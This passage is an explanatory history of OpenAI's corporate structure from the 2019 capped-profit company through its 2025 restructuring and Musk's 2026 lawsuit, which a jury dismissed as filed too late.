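Less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. It said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers would not give such sums to a charity but would invest them for a share of future profits.

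The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and any profits due to them above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would make no difference unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. A year earlier, Altman had considered a cap of 50 times the investment, according to a message from Zilis to Musk. OpenAI said it expected to set lower caps for later investors.

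The nonprofit's protection in ordinary circumstances was its control of the company:

- Its board governed OpenAI LP, and investors had no vote on how the board ran it.
- Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.
- Only a minority of the directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

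Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

This changed the founding promise. In 2015 the founders had argued that OpenAI could put everyone's interests first because it had no shareholders to pay. Under the new structure, it would have people to pay and would rely on its board to overrule them when necessary. In 2017 Brockman had written that turning the nonprofit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He could answer that the nonprofit still existed and was in charge, but most of its staff had moved to the company. When Altman sent Musk the announcement, Musk raised no objection and asked only that OpenAI "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the new company. According to OpenAI, he declined several offers of equity over the years.

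### Microsoft and GPT-3

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than seven times what the nonprofit raised in donations from 2016 to 2020. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said it could have built a product to cover its costs, but this would have changed its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead.

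The founders had been warier of Microsoft three years earlier. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement.

OpenAI removed the commitment to open source from its certificate of incorporation in April 2020, as it confirmed in its court motion. The next month it published a long paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In June it began selling access to the model through an online service, but it did not release the parameters.

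OpenAI gave three reasons for this. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research, the second was that few outsiders had the hardware to run so large a model, and the third was that OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the service. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let Microsoft build the model into its own products, while other customers could only send requests to OpenAI's service. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

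### GPT-4 and the dispute over motives

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after Microsoft announced a further investment of $10 billion. The technical report was almost 100 pages long, but OpenAI left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI did describe the model's risks and how it tested for them at length, as the Charter had led readers to expect.

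The Verge asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," he said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that giving AI away made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. But in 2016 he had already expected OpenAI to share its work early, largely to attract staff, and to stop later.

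He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected that to change. GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a long time to build, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same.

Three years earlier, Karen Hao had spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews for MIT Technology Review. She concluded that competition and the need for ever more money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. Musk wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". He made a similar charge when he sued the following year (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). By then he had his own AI company, xAI, and stood to gain if OpenAI slowed down. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI objected that outsiders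 who did not know what GPT-4 had learned from could not judge where it was likely to be biased or unreliable.

Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, because secrecy about a model's design serves both. Bostrom's argument about a comfortable lead implies that a laboratory sincerely worried about safety could also keep secrets from competitors. But the lead helps only if the laboratory is willing to slow down, and OpenAI now had investors who would profit if it did not. Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons supports the critics on GPT-4. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld before it had a product to sell and released in full the same year.

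### The board removes Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever, supported the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by then, received almost no warning and had no vote. Formally, the nonprofit's control over the company had worked as OpenAI described it in 2019.

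Altman was out for five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed it and apologised. Many employees also had money at stake, since Altman's removal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On November 22 Altman returned as chief executive under a new board that included only one of the four directors who had removed him.

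The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it would have controlled very little if the staff had left, and it could not make them stay. The board's conduct may have mattered as much as OpenAI's structure, because it never gave employees a detailed explanation that might have won them over. In March 2024, a law firm that had investigated for the new board concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he regained his seat as a director.

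## The lawsuit, the restructuring and the verdict, 2024 to 2026

### The claim of a founding agreement

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on February 29, 2024. His complaint relied on what he called the Founding Agreement, under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity and would share its technology unless safety required otherwise. He argued that OpenAI had broken this agreement by keeping GPT-4's design secret while Microsoft profited from the model. He asked the court to make OpenAI publish its research. He also asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

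Musk inferred the Founding Agreement from the founders' 2015 emails and the certificate of incorporation; they had never signed a document by that name. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed and published some of the emails within a week. Musk withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it.

Musk sued again on August 5, 2024, this time in federal court, and called the case a "textbook tale of altruism versus greed", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. His most important claim turned out to be breach of charitable trust, which means using a charitable gift for something other than its purpose. That claim suited his evidence better than a contract claim, because a donor can create a charitable trust without a signed contract if the purpose of the gift is specific enough.

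OpenAI replied that Musk had known about a for-profit plan and backed it. In its 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI cited the 2017 negotiations and added that Musk had said he needed most of the new company's equity because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. He also had advance notice of the capped-profit company in 2019. OpenAI also argued that its mission had never required it to open-source AGI, citing the qualified wording of its certificate and Sutskever's 2016 email.

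These replies are more effective against Musk's claim that his co-founders deceived him than on the question of whether OpenAI kept its public promises. A charity is meant to benefit the public, so Musk could not release OpenAI from its obligations by privately agreeing to the creation of a company. His approval of a capped-profit company under a nonprofit's control also did not cover every later change to that arrangement.

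### The plan to end nonprofit control

Meanwhile, in a post on December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed replacing the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that had ordinary shares. It explained that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional equity. The nonprofit would own shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education, but the new company would control OpenAI's business. This went further than the 2019 change, because the nonprofit would lose its power to overrule investors.

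Musk asked the court to block the change. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial, and Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said he intended to accept, as Varona reported. In February, a group of investors led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the bid, and OpenAI later called it a sham.

On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge for permission to file a brief in the case. Most had worked on AI safety or policy, and they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them there. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quoted a declaration by one of them, Todor Markov, who wrote that OpenAI had used its Charter as a "smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", while placing no real check on the company's growth. Markov's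 accusation was similar to Ben Thompson's suggestion in 2015 that the nonprofit mission was a way to recruit idealists.

Markov's evidence about Altman's motives was indirect. He said Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of making departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it, and inferred that Altman was probably also insincere about the Charter. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. The brief is better evidence of what the employees believed when they joined than of what Altman intended.

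OpenAI responded that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", and argued in its counterclaims that week that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the best-resourced in history. Neither statement answered the main objection, that the nonprofit would lose control.

On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. Hedley and colleagues had appealed to them in their open letter a few weeks earlier. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, including the public benefit corporation and the end of the caps on investors' returns.

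### A foundation with about a quarter of the shares

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, and OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft owned 27 percent, and other investors and employees owned the remaining 47 percent, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* also reports.

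By the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers valued the foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). That is about 23 percent of the company's $852 billion valuation. The lower percentage could reflect rounding or new shares OpenAI had since sold to investors.

The foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world, but in exchange it gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps and must share profits of any size with the other shareholders. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The old arrangement would have been worth more to the foundation only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, but that was the case the founders had in mind when they wrote about AGI benefiting everyone.

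With a quarter of the shares, the foundation would not normally control a company. Its control comes from special rights, which the attorneys general made a condition of letting the change go ahead. The main terms, from Delaware's statement of no objection and California's agreement with OpenAI, are these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
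- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, including stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation needed at least two directors, including the chair, who did not.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The safety rule is stricter than the law for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The committee's power resembles the "second key" over dangerous releases that Altman proposed to Musk in October 2015.

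It is less certain whether the foundation will use these powers. When the change took effect, every foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The University of Western Australia's article describes OpenAI as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder", which describes its ownership fairly but understates the foundation's legal powers. The 2025 terms made those powers clearer but would not stop employees from revolting again, as they did in November 2023.

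### Open weights again

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing its models' weights. Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. Sutskever had taken the opposite view in 2023, saying that OpenAI was wrong to have shared so much.

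OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. An open-weight model's trained parameters are published, so anyone can download and run it. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on one high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one has 21 billion and can run on a good laptop. The licence lets anyone change the models or sell products based on them. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so outsiders could not reproduce the models' training.

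Altman had delayed the release that summer for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI researchers then trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. They concluded that it still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. This tested Scott Alexander's objection to open release more directly than anything the founders had offered in 2015, though it covered only misuse of one model with the methods available then.

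Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable model, and kept its weights private. As of December 2026, it still generally withholds its leading models' weights and training data, along with most details of how it built them. It sells access to these models and publishes safety evaluations, rules for the models' behaviour and some of its research. This is close to what Sutskever described to his co-founders in 2016, but much less open than what Altman described to Steven Levy at OpenAI's launch.

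### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. The Ringer (2026) reports that Musk had contacted Brockman two days earlier to suggest a settlement and, when Brockman rebuffed him, replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America".

Three claims went to the nine jurors, none of them for fraud. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the foundation of breach of charitable trust. He accused all three and the company of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had wrongly profited at his expense, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought up to $150 billion, to be paid to the foundation rather than to him. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit structure ended.

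Musk told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyers relied on the 2015 exhibits to show that he had attached a purpose to his $38 million. In one, he warned Altman that he would not fund something that went in the wrong direction. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also argued that after the $10 billion Microsoft deal in 2023, OpenAI had given up on open source and safety and "enriched investors and insiders", as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

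Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. In his private notes from 2017, he had asked what would take him to $1 billion. Law360 reported that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had since signed large deals with OpenAI. How much the founders could gain from the company is a separate question from whether Musk's gifts came with enforceable conditions.

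Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the defence also argued that OpenAI had spent the donations years ago and had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. CBS News reported that Daniel Hemel and John Coates, law professors at New York University and Harvard, told the court that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company. Coates said it had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

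Altman testified that Musk had never opposed the for-profit plan and had at first demanded 90 percent of the company, according to *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026). He also said the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Sutskever said the for-profit talks arose from the discovery that progress needed "a big computer" and the question of how to pay for one. His account matches what he wrote in 2017 and explains why OpenAI wanted investors, but Musk's complaint was about what the investors received.

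Each side's lawyers accused the other side of caring too little about AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence about it and would not let them answer jurors' questions about it. She said the trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, not about whether AI would damage humanity. As a result, the jury heard a great deal about who owned OpenAI but very little about whether a nonprofit, or open research, had made AI safer. She also called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

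### Too late to sue

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a claim. Local News Matters reported that Gonzalez Rogers had told the jury to apply these limits, counting back from the federal lawsuit of August 5, 2024:

| Claim | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
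| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 5, 2022 |

CBS News also gave August 2021 as the cut-off for harm that Musk could sue over. *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that a claim was too late if, before its cut-off date, Musk knew or with reasonable diligence should have known that he could bring it.

Musk testified that he realised what was happening in three phases, and Finet describes his explanation for each in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. He accepted the 2019 company because it capped investors' returns. In 2020, when he criticised OpenAI's exclusive licence to Microsoft, Altman reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He concluded that Microsoft must expect a large financial return only in 2022, when he heard about the coming $10 billion investment.

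OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had known enough by 2019 or 2020. Whether they were right depended partly on what the founders had promised. If they had promised never to create a for-profit company, Musk had known of the breach since 2019. If they had promised to limit investors' returns and keep the nonprofit in charge, he could argue that the breach came later. He told the court that the 2023 deal had removed the caps, but OpenAI had stated in its April 2025 counterclaims that the capped-profit structure was still in place. His lawyers made a narrower point, according to Law360, that the deal gave Microsoft a larger stake that grew by 20 percent a year.

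Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to settle the question of timing herself, because the two sides disputed the facts. The jury was advisory, so she did not have to follow its verdict, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

According to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors answered yes to the two questions about whether the claims were too late. The verdict form's instructions then required them to skip every other question, including whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had done anything wrong, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim of breach of trust.

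Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he should have known of his claims, but they made no finding about OpenAI's mission. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which assumed that they had. He was right that the judge and jury had not ruled on the merits, but his phrase "calendar technicality" plays down the finding that he could have sued years earlier.

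### The appeal and the plan to sell shares

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that the decision set a precedent for looting charities. Whether he has filed the appeal is unconfirmed. In July 2026, his company xAI appealed the dismissal of a separate trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). An appeal in the founding case would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. The judge hinted at this difficulty after the verdict (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

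The verdict also removed an obstacle to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. Three weeks later, on June 8, ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had submitted preliminary paperwork to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's finances before investors see them, and does not commit the company to a sale. In May OpenAI was preparing to list at the end of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, but it is unclear whether it will keep to that date. Buyers would own part of OpenAI but could not choose its directors unless the foundation gave up its right to appoint them.
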